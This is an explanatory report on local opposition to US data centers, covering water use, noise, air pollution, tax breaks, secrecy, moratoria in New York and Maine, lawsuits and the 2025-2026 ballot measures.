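Data centers' share of local water use varies widely, even within Oregon. The City of Hillsboro (2026) reported that data centers there used about 111 million gallons in 2025, or 1.76 percent of the total. The city can treat 41.7 million gallons a day and needs about 30 million on its busiest day. *As Google’s water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more* (Ehrlich, 2026) reports that Google's share of the water in The Dalles, a city of about 16,200 people, rose from 12 percent in 2012 to a third in 2024. It reached nearly 40 percent in 2025, or almost 550 million gallons, according to OregonLive's *More Oregon water for Google’s data centers, more concern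 over secrecy* (2026).

The Dalles now wants to acquire national forest land and more than triple the size of its reservoir. Environmental groups say the water is for Google and fear for the salmon and steelhead downstream. The mayor, Richard Mays, says Google "is really not a factor," and the company denies being behind the plan. However, the city has added only about 1,700 people in 15 years, and its 2024 water plan sets aside at least a million gallons a day for an unnamed "large industrial user." Google used an average of about 1.5 million gallons a day in 2025. The city seems unlikely to need so large a reservoir without Google, even if officials would have wanted a bigger one anyway.

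In response, Google points to the $28.5 million it agreed to spend on wells, tanks and pumps. It says the storage system it handed over provides the city with more than 100 million additional gallons a year. Google's own use grew by roughly that much in 2025 alone.

Power plants can also take water from places already short of it. In Phoenix, data center growth could raise water stress by as much as 32 percent, according to an analysis by the nonprofit Ceres, reported by the trade publication Facilities Dive. Alston and colleagues found that power plants would account for 43 percent of the water use of three proposed Michigan campuses totaling 4,625 megawatts, and that much of this use would be far from the campuses. Spreading the campuses across the state would not change total water use, but it would reduce the largest effect on any one river basin from 6.7 percentage points of its available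 water to 2.8.

### Noise

Most of the noise comes from fans, which run day and night because the computers do. Ten identical fans are 10 decibels louder than one, which most people hear as about twice as loud. The sound of a small source drops by only about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, and the sound of a long row of fans drops by less. Air cooling uses less water but generally needs more fans, so a design that satisfies residents worried about water can be noisier.

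JLARC, Virginia's legislative auditor, found in its 2024 study that about a third of the state's data centers were near homes. The noise was generally too quiet to damage hearing, but it was constant, which was a real problem for some neighbors. A site can also comply with local noise limits and still bother people, because many limits use a decibel scale that gives little weight to low frequencies. Much of the hum that residents describe is low-frequency, and low frequencies pass through walls more easily than high ones. The noise complaint is credible close to a site but weak a mile or two away, and setbacks, barriers and quieter fans can reduce the problem.

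### Air pollution

Nearly every large data center has diesel generators for power cuts. Their exhaust contains nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and fine particles, which damage the heart and lungs. OPB warned that generators at Oregon's data centers could release massive amounts of diesel pollution into nearby communities if companies used them. So far, companies mostly run them for short tests. The Virginia auditors concluded that generator use was minimal and that existing rules largely limited the harm. A long blackout in a place with dozens of data centers would cause more pollution, because all the generators would run at once.

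A study by the Environmental Data & Governance Initiative, cited in Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*, found above-average air pollution within a mile of data centers regulated by the Environmental Protection Agency. But companies often build data centers in cities and industrial areas, where the air was already worse, so this doesn't show that the data centers caused the pollution.

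On-site gas turbines are a more serious concern, because they can run all day for months or years. Developers install them when the grid can't supply enough power in time. The best-known case is in Memphis, where xAI (now SpaceXAI) opened its first Colossus site in 2024. Aerial photographs taken for the Southern Environmental Law Center in spring 2025 showed 35 turbines there. xAI had no air permit for them, and local officials treated them as temporary equipment that could run without one for up to a year. In July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines, and xAI said it would fit them with pollution controls.

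It is harder to establish how much the turbines harmed people in the surrounding neighborhoods. A contractor working for the city sampled the air at three places over two days in June 2025 and found no dangerous levels of the ten pollutants it measured. The law center objected that the tests left out ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Two days of samples also can't show what residents breathe over a year. The case is strong evidence that a company ran a large power plant in a city without the usual review, but weaker evidence that the plant made people ill.

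In Pittsylvania County, Virginia, the developer Balico proposed a much bigger project, with a 3,500-megawatt gas plant beside its data centers. Harvard researchers estimated that the plant would emit 326 tonnes of fine particles a year and cause $625 million in cumulative healthcare costs, according to Gutierrez (2026), in *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers*, a study for the climate consultancy Carbon Direct. The law center released the estimate three days before the county's vote in April 2025, residents cited it repeatedly, and the supervisors rejected the project. The figures come from a model of the plant at full size, so they indicate what the county avoided only if Balico would have built all of it.

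### Tax breaks and jobs

States mostly help data centers through sales-tax exemptions, while cities and counties reduce property taxes. Rogers and colleagues cite a count of 36 states whose laws authorize incentives for data centers. An exemption is worth far more to a data center than to most businesses because its equipment is so expensive and wears out so quickly. A 6 percent sales tax on $10 billion of servers would raise $600 million. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) assumes that AI chips last about five years, so the state could forgo a similar amount each time a data center replaces them.

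Virginia's tax exemption cost $928 million in fiscal year 2023, according to the state's auditors. They also found that a typical data center of 250,000 square feet employs about 50 people full time, roughly half of them contractors. About 1,500 people work on a site at the busiest point of construction. The auditors credited the industry with 74,000 jobs across Virginia, but that number includes jobs in construction, at suppliers and at the shops where these workers spend their wages.

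Whether a tax exemption loses money for a state depends on whether the company would have built there without it. If a $100 million exemption attracts a project that pays $40 million in other taxes, the state gains $40 million, because without the project it would not have collected the $100 million either. If the company would have come anyway, the state loses $100 million. States can't observe what a company would have done without the exemption, and companies have an incentive to say that it was decisive.

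Local governments often benefit more from data centers than states do, because many tax the buildings and computers while the state gives up its sales tax. In five Virginia localities with established data center markets, the industry's share of local revenue ranged from less than 1 percent to 31 percent, with the highest share in Loudoun County, the center of Data Center Alley. Data centers add no students to local schools and need few services, so most of that money can go to other purposes or lower tax rates.

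The Dalles got a less favorable deal. Its agreements with Google, which the county also signed, cut property taxes on the data centers by 92 percent. Google paid $7.3 million in 2025, including a community service fee, and employs about 200 people in the city, according to Ehrlich. ITPro's *Google data centre soaks up a third of Oregon city's water supply* put the tax breaks at up to $260 million, or up to $1.3 million for each of those jobs. The city also plans to spend $260 million on its water system over 20 years. Google's payments should cover almost a quarter of that, and loans and higher water rates will cover the rest.

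Opponents are right that almost any data center brings few permanent jobs, but they are often wrong to say it brings little money. Whether it does depends mainly on how much tax the local government agreed to waive.

### Secrecy

Nondisclosure agreements are common, as the survey of Virginia localities showed, and companies have ordinary commercial reasons for them. A landowner who learns that Google is the buyer will ask for a higher price, and a rival may want the same site or the same power. The developer also may not have a tenant yet. But an agreement that binds public officials also keeps the information from voters.

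Companies can also use a shell company, a legal entity with no other business, to hide their identity. In Franklin Township, Indiana, Google's name stayed off a proposal worth about $1 billion for nearly six months. A resident's public records request prompted a reporter at WFYI, the local public broadcaster, to investigate, and she identified Google in July 2025. According to Gutierrez, the news united opponents from both parties, and Google withdrew in September, minutes before the council was due to vote.

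The longest fight over disclosure was about Google's water use in The Dalles. In 2021 the company barred city officials from revealing how much water it planned to use (Parks, 2021, *Residents seek more transparency from Google in water deal with The Dalles*). When The Oregonian asked for figures on past use, the city called them a trade secret and sued the newspaper to keep them private. Google paid more than $100,000 toward that case, according to WaterWatch's *Google’s Water Use Soaring in the Dalles, Records Show*. The city gave up after 13 months and released the records.

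Google executive Ben Townsend later told OPB that the company had been protecting the physical security of its sites. That explanation is hard to reconcile with its competitors' behavior. Fortune's *Is Google a bad neighbor?* reported that many other companies routinely shared their water needs, and Google itself began publishing its water use by location around the time of the settlement.

Opponents sometimes suspect secrecy where there is none. In Monroe County, Georgia, residents fought a proposal partly over a nondisclosure agreement. The agreement turned out to concern a different project, and the county had refused to sign it. Still, secrecy makes the other complaints harder to settle. Residents can't check a promise about water or noise if they don't know how the site will be cooled, and they can't judge a tax break without knowing whether the recipient needs it.

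### Which complaint matters most to opponents

Researchers who have tried to rank the complaints reached different answers, mainly because they counted different things.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap Pro, in Gizmodo | Contested projects in which a complaint came up | Water, in more than 40% |
| Gutierrez | Passages from about 500 documents on seven defeated or stalled projects | Lack of transparency, the leading argument in four of seven |
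| Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide* | 243 Reddit posts opposing data centers | Use of water and power, 42.8%; siting disputes and secrecy, 34.2% |

Heatmap Pro, a data service, drew on press coverage of nearly 100 contested projects. A project counts toward the total for water whether water was the main objection or one of five, so this method favors complaints that many people mention over those that matter most to a few. Energy use and electricity prices came next after water, and CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback* lists noise among the other frequent objections.

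Gutierrez instead measured how much of the argument each complaint took up, and he found both patterns. Water and other resource burdens appeared in nearly all of the 46 stopped or stalled projects he tracked, while secrecy dominated in four of the seven he studied closely. But he chose those seven partly to cover a range of complaints, so they are weak evidence of how often secrecy dominates elsewhere. His sample also contains no projects that went ahead despite opposition. If hidden buyers make a project easier to defeat, secrecy will be more prominent among defeated projects than among contested projects overall.

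The people in the Reddit study may live nowhere near a data center, and some are in Canada. Koyama and her coauthors had a language model label about 800 posts as for, against or neutral, and then grouped the model's explanations by similarity. Each opposing post could belong to only one group, although most groups shared words such as "electricity." The researchers also instructed the model to count any post expressing worry about water or power as opposed, which favored resource concerns. The model marked 96 posts as favorable, but the researchers kept only 12 of them when sorting by theme, and some of the others were not favorable.

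A national poll gives yet another ranking, though only of the complaints it covered. In a 2026 Pew Research Center survey that Koyama and colleagues cite, 39 percent of Americans thought data centers were bad for the environment, 38 percent thought they raised home energy costs and 30 percent thought they made life worse for people nearby.

Water is probably the most widespread complaint, and secrecy is probably often what angers people most once a fight is under way. Neither ranking shows what would change opponents' minds, because residents have a reason to stress whatever their officials can legally act on, and people who simply don't want a data center nearby may still talk about water. In San Marcos, Texas, where protecting an aquifer was the main argument, the developer returned with stricter commitments on water use after an initial defeat. In February 2026, the council heard more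 than 130 public comments and rejected the project again, 5 to 2.

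## How can residents stop a data center?

Residents rarely have the legal power to stop a data center themselves. Unless they can force a referendum, they have to persuade the developer, the officials who control the land, or a judge to stop it. Each of these routes has worked at least once since 2025, but most depend on residents acting before the developer has its permits. The most popular measure, a moratorium, often doesn't apply to the project that prompted it.

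### Making the developer withdraw

Google withdrew its request to rezone about 470 acres in Franklin Township, in Indianapolis, before the city-county council voted on it. A developer that expects to lose has good reasons to withdraw first. Under many zoning codes, an applicant must wait, often for a year, before resubmitting a rejected plan, and withdrawing may avoid that wait. It also spares the company a formal defeat that opponents elsewhere can cite.

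A withdrawal may not stop a data center for good, though, because the council has not ruled on it and the same company or another one can apply again. Public pressure also works only when the council has to vote on a project, so it does little against by-right projects, which need no council vote.

Local news coverage may give residents more time to organize. In 60 percent of counties with at least three local outlets, journalists had reported on a project by the month it first appeared in Miklian's records, compared with 40 percent of counties with fewer outlets. In 11 of the 15 counties where reporters gave the date of an upcoming meeting or vote, residents attended, asked questions or spoke. It is less clear that coverage changed what officials did. Over the following five months, 11 of 82 counties with coverage adopted a restriction on data centers, as did 10 of 82 without it.

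### Refusing the land-use approval

If the developer doesn't withdraw, the elected body can refuse the project. In September 2025, the town council of Tarboro, North Carolina, voted 6 to 1 against a $6.4 billion data center. A refusal needs no new law and no finding that data centers are harmful in general, because the land stays under its existing rules.

How likely a court is to uphold a refusal depends on what the developer asked for. Courts generally treat a rezoning as a legislative choice and defer to officials who had any reasonable basis for their decision. But in many states, officials considering a special use permit act more like judges and must decide from the evidence at the hearing whether the project meets the standards in the ordinance. A study of noise at the property line counts as evidence, but statements from residents that they don't want the project may not, even if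 200 people make them. If residents persuade officials to refuse a permit without presenting expert evidence, the developer can therefore win on appeal.

A refusal covers only one application, so the council in San Marcos had to reject the same project twice. A developer can also take the project to a neighboring jurisdiction or sue.

### When the developer sues

Saline Township, a farming community in southeastern Michigan with about 2,300 residents, rejected a data center project that went ahead anyway. In September 2025 its board voted 4 to 1 against rezoning about 575 acres for the developer Related Digital. The company and the landowners sued within days, arguing that the township was practicing exclusionary zoning, or shutting out a lawful land use altogether. Michigan law forbids this if there is a demonstrated need for the use in the area and a suitable place for it in the township.

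The township settled in October by signing a consent judgment, an agreement that a judge enters as a court order, which allowed the campus to go ahead. In return the developer accepted limits on water use and noise and agreed to pay about $14 million for fire services, farmland preservation and community projects. The campus, meant for OpenAI and Oracle, would draw more than a gigawatt.

No court decided whether the refusal was legal, so the case is weak evidence of how strong the developer's argument was. It better illustrates why going to court is expensive and risky for a small township. The township has little money for lawyers, and if it loses, the judge may let the developer build without the concessions a settlement would have secured. The developer's legal fees are trivial next to a project worth billions of dollars. Neighbors who still object after such a settlement are in a weak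 position, because they weren't parties to the case and a court order now backs the project.

A total ban on data centers can be easier to challenge legally than a set of demanding rules, even though residents may see it as the strongest protection. The risk is greatest in states such as Michigan and Pennsylvania, where the law disfavors complete bans on a lawful use. Local governments can reduce this risk by allowing data centers somewhere, for example in one industrial district with strict standards.

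### When residents sue

Residents can also sue, and their best argument is often that officials didn't follow the required procedure. Judges are reluctant to overrule officials on whether a data center is a good use of land, but they will check whether officials gave proper notice and followed the required steps.

The Prince William Digital Gateway in northern Virginia is the largest project to fail this way. QTS and Compass planned to build as many as 37 data centers on about 2,100 acres next to Manassas National Battlefield Park. In December 2023, after a hearing that lasted more than 24 hours, the county's supervisors voted 4 to 3, with one abstention, to rezone the land. Nearby homeowners sued, and in August 2025 a circuit court judge voided the rezonings because the county had not advertised the hearing as the law required. The appeal failed in 2026, and the project was then withdrawn.

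A county can normally fix a mistake like this easily by advertising the hearing correctly and voting again. But the supervisors had approved the project in the last weeks of their term, and the new board's chair, Deshundra Jefferson, had campaigned against it. The lawsuit stopped the project partly because it returned the decision to a less friendly board. If the same officials had still been in office, the homeowners might have won only a delay.

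Lawsuits challenging a data center's approval are hard to bring. Plaintiffs usually have to show that the decision harms them in particular, which tends to limit the right to sue to close neighbors. Deadlines are also short. In Virginia, anyone contesting a rezoning has 30 days to file. And if the county made no procedural mistake, plaintiffs may have no grounds to sue.

### Moratoria

Refusals and lawsuits deal with one project at a time, while a moratorium temporarily halts a whole category of development, usually so that officials can write rules for it. Most local moratoria on data centers are pauses of this kind rather than outright bans, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). A moratorium alone doesn't settle whether a data center may be built, because when it ends, officials have to adopt new rules, extend the pause or go back to the old rules.

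City councils, county commissions and township boards adopt most data center moratoria, but their power to do so comes from the state. Statutes in California and Maine allow and regulate local moratoria. Virginia's supreme court ruled in 1975 that Fairfax County had no authority to suspend the filing of site plans, so a Virginia county that wants to stop data centers takes less legal risk by changing its zoning. States can also take such powers away from local governments.

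A local moratorium also applies only within the boundary of the government that adopted it. Miklian matched 110 projects with the restrictions that governments in the same county had adopted soon after the announcement. Of the 175 matches, 80 involved city rules, 39 county rules and 31 township rules. A county can therefore have a city or township restriction on record while most of its land remains open to developers.

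Local pauses on data centers vary in length. Birmingham, Alabama, paused applications for 180 days. Hughes (2026) reported in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* that the Long Island town of Brookhaven was considering an 18-month pause. State law often sets the limit. In California, an emergency moratorium starts at 45 days and can last at most two years. In Maine, a town can pause development for 180 days at a time and then extend the pause.

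The US Constitution sets a looser limit. In a 2002 case about Lake Tahoe, the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month moratorium was not automatically a "taking" for which the government had to pay landowners. But the court added that a moratorium of more than a year may deserve special skepticism. A short moratorium during which officials study the issue is therefore much easier to defend than one they keep renewing while doing nothing.

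A developer with a vested right can continue a project under the old rules despite a moratorium. States differ on when this right begins. In Washington State, a complete application for a building permit is enough. In California, the developer generally needs the permit and must also have done substantial work in reliance on it. A moratorium can therefore stop more projects in states where rights vest later. Vesting rules also give developers a reason to file quickly if they hear that a council is considering a moratorium.

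Birmingham's council voted unanimously for a six-month pause on new applications for data centers of 20 megawatts or more. The pause gave residents time to press for a say in where future data centers go. It did not apply to two projects, an expansion by the data center company DC Blox and an "AI Factory" by the cloud company Nebius, so it did not help residents who wanted to stop either one.

Independence, Missouri, paused new applications for data centers and battery storage but expressly exempted a Nebius project that was already under review. Officials may include such an exemption because they think the developer would win in court, or because they want the project. Residents can't tell which from the wording of the ordinance, but either way the pause doesn't stop the project.

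For people fighting a particular project, a moratorium's date and exemptions matter more than its length. A 60-day pause that covers pending applications can do more to stop the project than a two-year pause that covers only new ones.

### How far restrictions have spread

Miklian counts 603 local restrictions in 445 counties since January 2017, including both moratoria and permanent rules. Local governments adopted 11 of them before 2025, 58 in 2025, and 534 in 2026.

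The exact figure is uncertain. The 603 records come from Moratorium Nation, a dataset on moratoria in several industries. Moratorium Nation flags 234 of them for checking against the original source. A flagged record isn't necessarily wrong, and 369 restrictions would remain even if all the flagged records were removed. The dataset may also omit some restrictions, since the systematic search ran only from May to July 2026 and could have missed those adopted later.

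The number still in force is less certain, because a pause can stay labeled "active" after it lapses if no one updates its record. The dataset lists 548 restrictions as active or extended, 19 as expired, and 36 as replaced or withdrawn by local governments. Few expirations would be expected because so many restrictions were adopted in 2026, but six-month pauses from the spring were due to end by the fall.

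Most of the counties were not reacting to a project that Miklian could identify:

| Project history when the county first adopted a restriction | Counties | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No project on record | 256 | 57.5% |
| A project already announced | 147 | 33.0% |
| Order of events unclear | 33 | 7.4% |
| Projects recorded only afterwards | 9 | 2.0% |

Miklian thinks the 256 counties were preparing for proposals that might come. That is probably true of many of them, though some may have been responding to a project that was still secret or missing from his four sources. But 27 percent of counties with a project on record adopted a restriction, compared with 10 percent of the others.

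In counties with a project, officials tended to act quickly or not at all. Of the first restrictions adopted within about two years of a project's announcement, 33 came in the month of the announcement or the next five months, nine in the following six months and 12 in the year after that. Early action makes sense because a restriction can bind a project only before permits are issued. It is harder to determine whether early restrictions reduce construction.

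Restrictions also seem to spread from place to place. Linn County, Iowa, paused new data center applications in the summer of 2026. Seven weeks after Iowa Public Radio covered that pause, the city council of Waterloo, in another Iowa county, adopted its own. Waterloo residents also had a local reason to object, because they had learned that their city had offered a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar.

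Miklian tested whether opposition groups help restrictions spread between counties. In a typical month, about one county in 900 adopted its first restriction. In the three months after a neighboring county with a shared opposition group had adopted one, the rate was five in 54. The difference is very large, but it rests on five cases. Once he allowed for other influences, such as the state and whether the county had its own project, the result was also compatible with no effect. Groups may also choose to work in places that were already likely to adopt restrictions, which would produce the same pattern.

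### New York's statewide pause

A state moratorium can apply to every project within the state's borders, at least for the permits the state controls. In 2026 legislators in 15 states considered moratoria or bans on data centers, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited by Hughes, but none was in effect by July 1. The bills varied widely, and one in Georgia would have barred local governments from permitting data centers until December 2028, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026).

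New York's legislature went furthest. On June 4, 2026, it passed a data center moratorium, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul neither signed nor vetoed it, but on July 14 she issued Executive Order No. 62, which immediately imposed a narrower pause. Her office said the bill was complex and needed more work, the Associated Press reported in *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (ABC11, 2026).

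The table compares the order with the bill and with LD 307, the bill that failed in Maine.

| | New York's order | New York's bill | Maine's LD 307 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size covered | 50 MW and above | 20 MW and above | 20 MW and above |
| What it pauses | Discretionary state environmental permits | State environmental permits | State and local permits |
| Main exceptions | Applications complete before July 14, 2026; facilities serving manufacturing, medical care, education or research | Projects already under construction; permit renewals and modifications | None for the project in Jay |
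| End date | When a state review is finished | After one year | November 1, 2027 |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Passed, not signed | Vetoed |

The order stops the Department of Environmental Conservation from issuing discretionary permits, which the department can refuse or attach conditions to after weighing the facts. It does not affect local approvals. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) explains that a project can still go ahead if it needs only zoning and building permits, or if its state application was already complete. The order therefore does not block every new large data center in New York, although Hochul's announcement was widely understood to mean something close to that.

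A developer could also try to avoid the order by staying just below 50 megawatts. The order makes this harder by treating facilities on adjoining sites as one data center, according to Phillips Lytle's *New York State Issues Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Two separate 49-megawatt sites in different towns would still be exempt from the order, but the bill would cover them.

The length of the pause is unclear. Hochul's press release gave a maximum of one year, but her order has no deadline. The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service finishes a statewide environmental review of data centers, including their effects on the grid, water and air. Phillips Lytle, a law firm that advises developers, expected this discrepancy to create uncertainty for developers. The pause could last longer than a year if the review runs late. Hochul could also end it sooner by withdrawing her order, which,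 unlike repealing a statute, doesn't require the legislature.

It is also unclear how much construction the order delays. It cites nearly 12 gigawatts of data center requests waiting to connect to New York's grid in May 2026, including more than 8 gigawatts that joined the queue in 2025. Some of those projects would not have needed a discretionary state permit, and developers often request power for projects they never build. New York has more than 130 data centers, but the Associated Press noted that the state had not been a destination for the largest ones. That probably made a pause easier to adopt there than it would be in Virginia or Texas.

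Besides lowering the threshold, the bill would put large data centers in their own classes for electricity and water rates and require a public hearing before future permits. Developers would have to get at least a third of their energy from renewable sources. Hochul's order addresses some of the same issues less strictly. It directs regulators to consider a developer-funded program for improving the grid, and it has the state write guidance for towns negotiating benefits from a project.

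Hochul could still sign the bill after issuing the order, as her office pointed out in July. She won re-election in November, and the climate coalition NY Renews urged her to sign before the end of the year. On December 2 the bill had not yet reached her desk, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026). Kristen Gonzalez, the senator who sponsored the bill, stood beside Hochul when she signed the order in July. On December 2 Gonzalez spoke at a rally as lawmakers argued that the order was not enough.

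### How Maine's bill failed

Maine nearly became the first state to pause permits for large data centers. LD 307 would have stopped state and local permitting of data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 1, 2027, while a 13-member council studied how to regulate them. The bill passed the House 79 to 62 and the Senate 21 to 13, according to The Maine Monitor's *Jay data center can proceed*, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24, 2026.

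In vetoing the moratorium bill, Maine Governor Mills objected to its effect on a single project, a $550 million data center planned in the town of Jay on the site of a paper mill that had closed in 2023. In her veto letter, published by the Office of the Governor of Maine (2026), she wrote that the project would bring more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. She called a moratorium "appropriate" and said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted Jay. Central Maine reported that she had pushed for that exemption before the final votes, but lawmakers rejected it.

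The developers already had a contract and several permits, but these apparently weren't enough to protect them. One developer, Tony McDonald, told Jay's select board in March that "the moratorium would kill this project." Officials in Birmingham and Independence exempted the projects that were furthest along, and their pauses passed, while Maine's bill failed after legislators refused to exempt one project.

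An attempt to override the veto failed in the House. Members voted 72 to 65 in favor, about 20 votes short of the two-thirds needed.

Maine therefore has no statewide moratorium. Some towns have their own, including eight where voters approved bans on November 3, one of them permanent (O'Connor, 2026, *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections*). Mills also set up an advisory council by executive order to conduct the study the bill would have required. Its draft report, open for public comment in early December, recommends protections for the environment, energy and the economy (Budion, 2026, *In draft report, advisory council says Maine needs thorough protections*). The proposed rules would also remove several incentives developers often seek (Shepherd, 2026, *What Maine's proposed data center rules would do*). The final report is due by January 29, 2027.

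The moratorium is back before a new legislature, which was due to be sworn in on December 2. If it passes, a new governor, Hannah Pingree, will decide whether to sign it. Senator Nicole Grohoski resubmitted the text with the same end date, November 1, 2027, according to *Sen. Grohoski, Sen.-elect Warren announce plan for regulating data centers* (Butts, 2026), a press release from the state's Senate Democrats. She wrote it as an emergency measure, which would take effect immediately but needs two-thirds of both chambers. LD 307 won only 56 percent of the votes cast in the House. A simple majority could pass the moratorium as an ordinary law, but in Maine such laws take effect 90 days after the session ends. If the session runs into June, as it often does, the moratorium would begin in September and expire within weeks.

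## What has the issue done in elections?

In ballot measures on data centers, American voters have sided against them almost every time, typically by about three to one. The issue's effect on who wins office is harder to measure, because candidates run on many issues and voters in both parties dislike data centers. Several local officials who approved a data center later lost their seats, but there is much less evidence from state and federal races.

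### The races of November 2025

Georgia's voters elect the Public Service Commission, which sets most of the state's electricity prices. On November 4, 2025, Democrats Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard unseated two Republican commissioners by about 25 points each. They campaigned against rising power bills and argued that households shouldn't pay for the power plants that data centers need. The same day, Democrat Abigail Spanberger won the governor's race in Virginia after saying that data centers should pay their fair share of electricity costs. Democrat Mikie Sherrill won the governor's race in New Jersey after promising to declare a state of emergency over utility bills. All four talked more about who pays for electricity than about stopping construction.

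Fortune (2025) wrote that the results suggested voters cared about data centers, but noted that no exit poll had yet shown whether the issue influenced their votes. A rough test is to compare each result with the 2024 presidential vote in the same state.

| Race | Democratic margin, president 2024 | Democratic margin, November 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia governor | +6 | +15 | 9 points |
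| New Jersey governor | +6 | +14 | 8 points |
| Georgia commission (both seats) | −2 | about +25 | about 27 points |

Virginia has far more data centers than New Jersey, yet the vote shifted by almost the same amount in both states. That fits a general swing against the president's party better than a backlash against data centers. Electricity bills mattered in New Jersey, but the losing Republican candidate, Jack Ciattarelli, also campaigned on them and blamed the Democrats' energy policies.

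Georgia moved much further, probably in part because of anger over utility bills, since the commission controls little else that voters care about. Turnout probably also contributed, because fewer than a third as many Georgians voted as in 2024, and Atlanta, a heavily Democratic city, was electing a mayor the same day. Many of the bill increases paid for a nuclear plant that Georgia Power had started long before the AI boom, so a vote against high bills wasn't necessarily a vote against data centers.

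### Local officials who lost their seats

The 2023 recall of two port officials in Cascade Locks, Oregon, is clearer evidence of the issue's effect on voters than any governor's race. A data center was the main dispute there. Town elections also involve fewer issues, and voters in a recall decide only whether to remove a particular official. The 2024 council election in Warrenton, Virginia, is slightly weaker evidence, because voters in a regular election can have other reasons to want new members.

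The city council in Festus, Missouri, approved a $6 billion data center. Voters then ousted every incumbent on the ballot in April 2026, Krawczyk reported in *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026*.

These defeats can change what happens to a project, as in Prince William County, Virginia. In a 2023 primary, Deshundra Jefferson beat the county board's incumbent chair, who supported the Digital Gateway project. After a judge voided the project's rezonings, her board would have had to vote on them again.

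Nobody has counted how many officials approved a data center and kept their seats. News outlets have little reason to cover a council member who votes for a project and then wins re-election, so the known cases of officials losing their seats probably exaggerate the risk.

### The first referendum

On April 7, 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, a small city north of Milwaukee in a Republican county, passed an anti-data-center referendum by 2,710 votes to 1,371, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Katzenberger (2026), in *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*, described the vote as the first of its kind. The campaign grew out of the council's August 2025 agreement with the developer Vantage, whose campus there has President Trump's backing.

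The measure requires the city to get voters' approval before creating a large tax incremental district, in which a city pays for roads and pipes and recovers the money from the extra property tax that new development brings in. The threshold is $10 million in either project costs or the district's starting property value. The measure doesn't ban anything or mention data centers. It applies only to future districts, so it didn't affect the Vantage campus, and a developer who doesn't ask for this kind of help doesn't need a vote.

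### The ballots of November 3, 2026

Voters decided five more local measures before November and took the restrictive side each time. On November 3, they decided dozens more. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) sorts the 41 measures that Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election encyclopedia, tracked that day. The table combines some of its categories.

| What the measure would do | Measures | Result |
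|---|---|---|
| Ban data centers completely | 5 | All passed |
| Ban large data centers, or ban them with narrow exceptions | 12 | All passed |
| Pause development for six months | 3 | All passed |
| Require voters' approval for certain large projects | 2 | Both passed |
| Add zoning rules or financial guarantees | 3 | All passed |
| Advise officials to oppose data centers | 2 | Both passed |
| Advise officials to support data centers | 7 | All failed |
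| Rezone land or otherwise help a project proceed | 6 | All failed |
| Require extra review of large industrial projects | 1 | Failed |

The last measure, in Harwood, North Dakota, was the only one on which the restrictive side lost.

Few of the votes were close. On the 42 questions Miklian identified, the restrictive side won between 60.1 and 88.3 percent of the vote, with a median of 77.2 percent. Of the 38 places he could match with 2024 presidential results, 29 had voted for Trump. In Trenton, Ohio, 79.7 percent of voters supported the restriction, and Trump had won 77.0 percent of the two-party vote. If the same people voted both times, roughly three-quarters of Trump's voters there must have supported the restriction, even if every Harris voter did too.

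The practical effects of these votes vary. Ten of Miklian's 42 questions were only advisory. In Wilmington, Ohio, by contrast, residents gathered enough signatures to challenge the rezoning of four parcels for a proposed $6 billion data center. About 80 percent of voters rejected each rezoning, according to The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*. In Ashville, Ohio, voters rejected a summary of terms meant to guide the village's negotiations with the company EdgeConneX. That vote was less decisive for the project because it came at an earlier step than a zoning decision.

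### Why the totals differ

| Count | Period | Measures | Restrictive side won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miklian | November 3 | 42 | 42 |
| Bonatesta, for Ballotpedia | November 3 | 41 | 40 |
| Fortune | November election | 45 | 44 |
| Ballotpedia, full year | January 1 to November 13 | 47 | 46 |

The Fortune figure comes from Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026). The full-year figure of 47 comes from McCauley's *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (2026), which adds six earlier votes to Ballotpedia's 41.

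The perfect record in Miklian's count depends on leaving out Harwood. That choice is defensible because he counts only questions specifically about data centers, and Harwood's covered large industrial projects in general. Miklian and Ballotpedia both count 13 defeated pro-development measures, but Miklian counts 29 approved restrictions and Ballotpedia counts 27.

What counts as a data center measure is partly a matter of judgment. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that would use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Ballotpedia includes that measure even though it could also apply to a factory. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot*, another tracker, counts a voter-approval rule only if it was written to stop a data center.

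National trackers can also miss votes in small towns. Ballotpedia lists four measures in Maine on November 3, while O'Connor reported that voters in eight Maine towns had approved bans. The national total is therefore probably higher than 41, and the Maine votes missing from the count approved bans.

### Harwood and Clarksville

Harwood, North Dakota, has about 940 residents and is getting a multibillion-dollar Applied Digital campus. A measure on the ballot there would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved another large project. In *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, Greenwood (2026) reports that voters rejected the measure 325 to 105 and that it wouldn't have affected the Applied Digital campus.

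That headline overstates what the voters decided, because a resident could have disliked the Applied Digital campus and still voted no. Mayor Blake Hankey, who opposed the measure, said that it could have affected other businesses and would have been a financial burden on such a small city. Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026) reported that supporters said a campaign against the measure had played a major role in its defeat.

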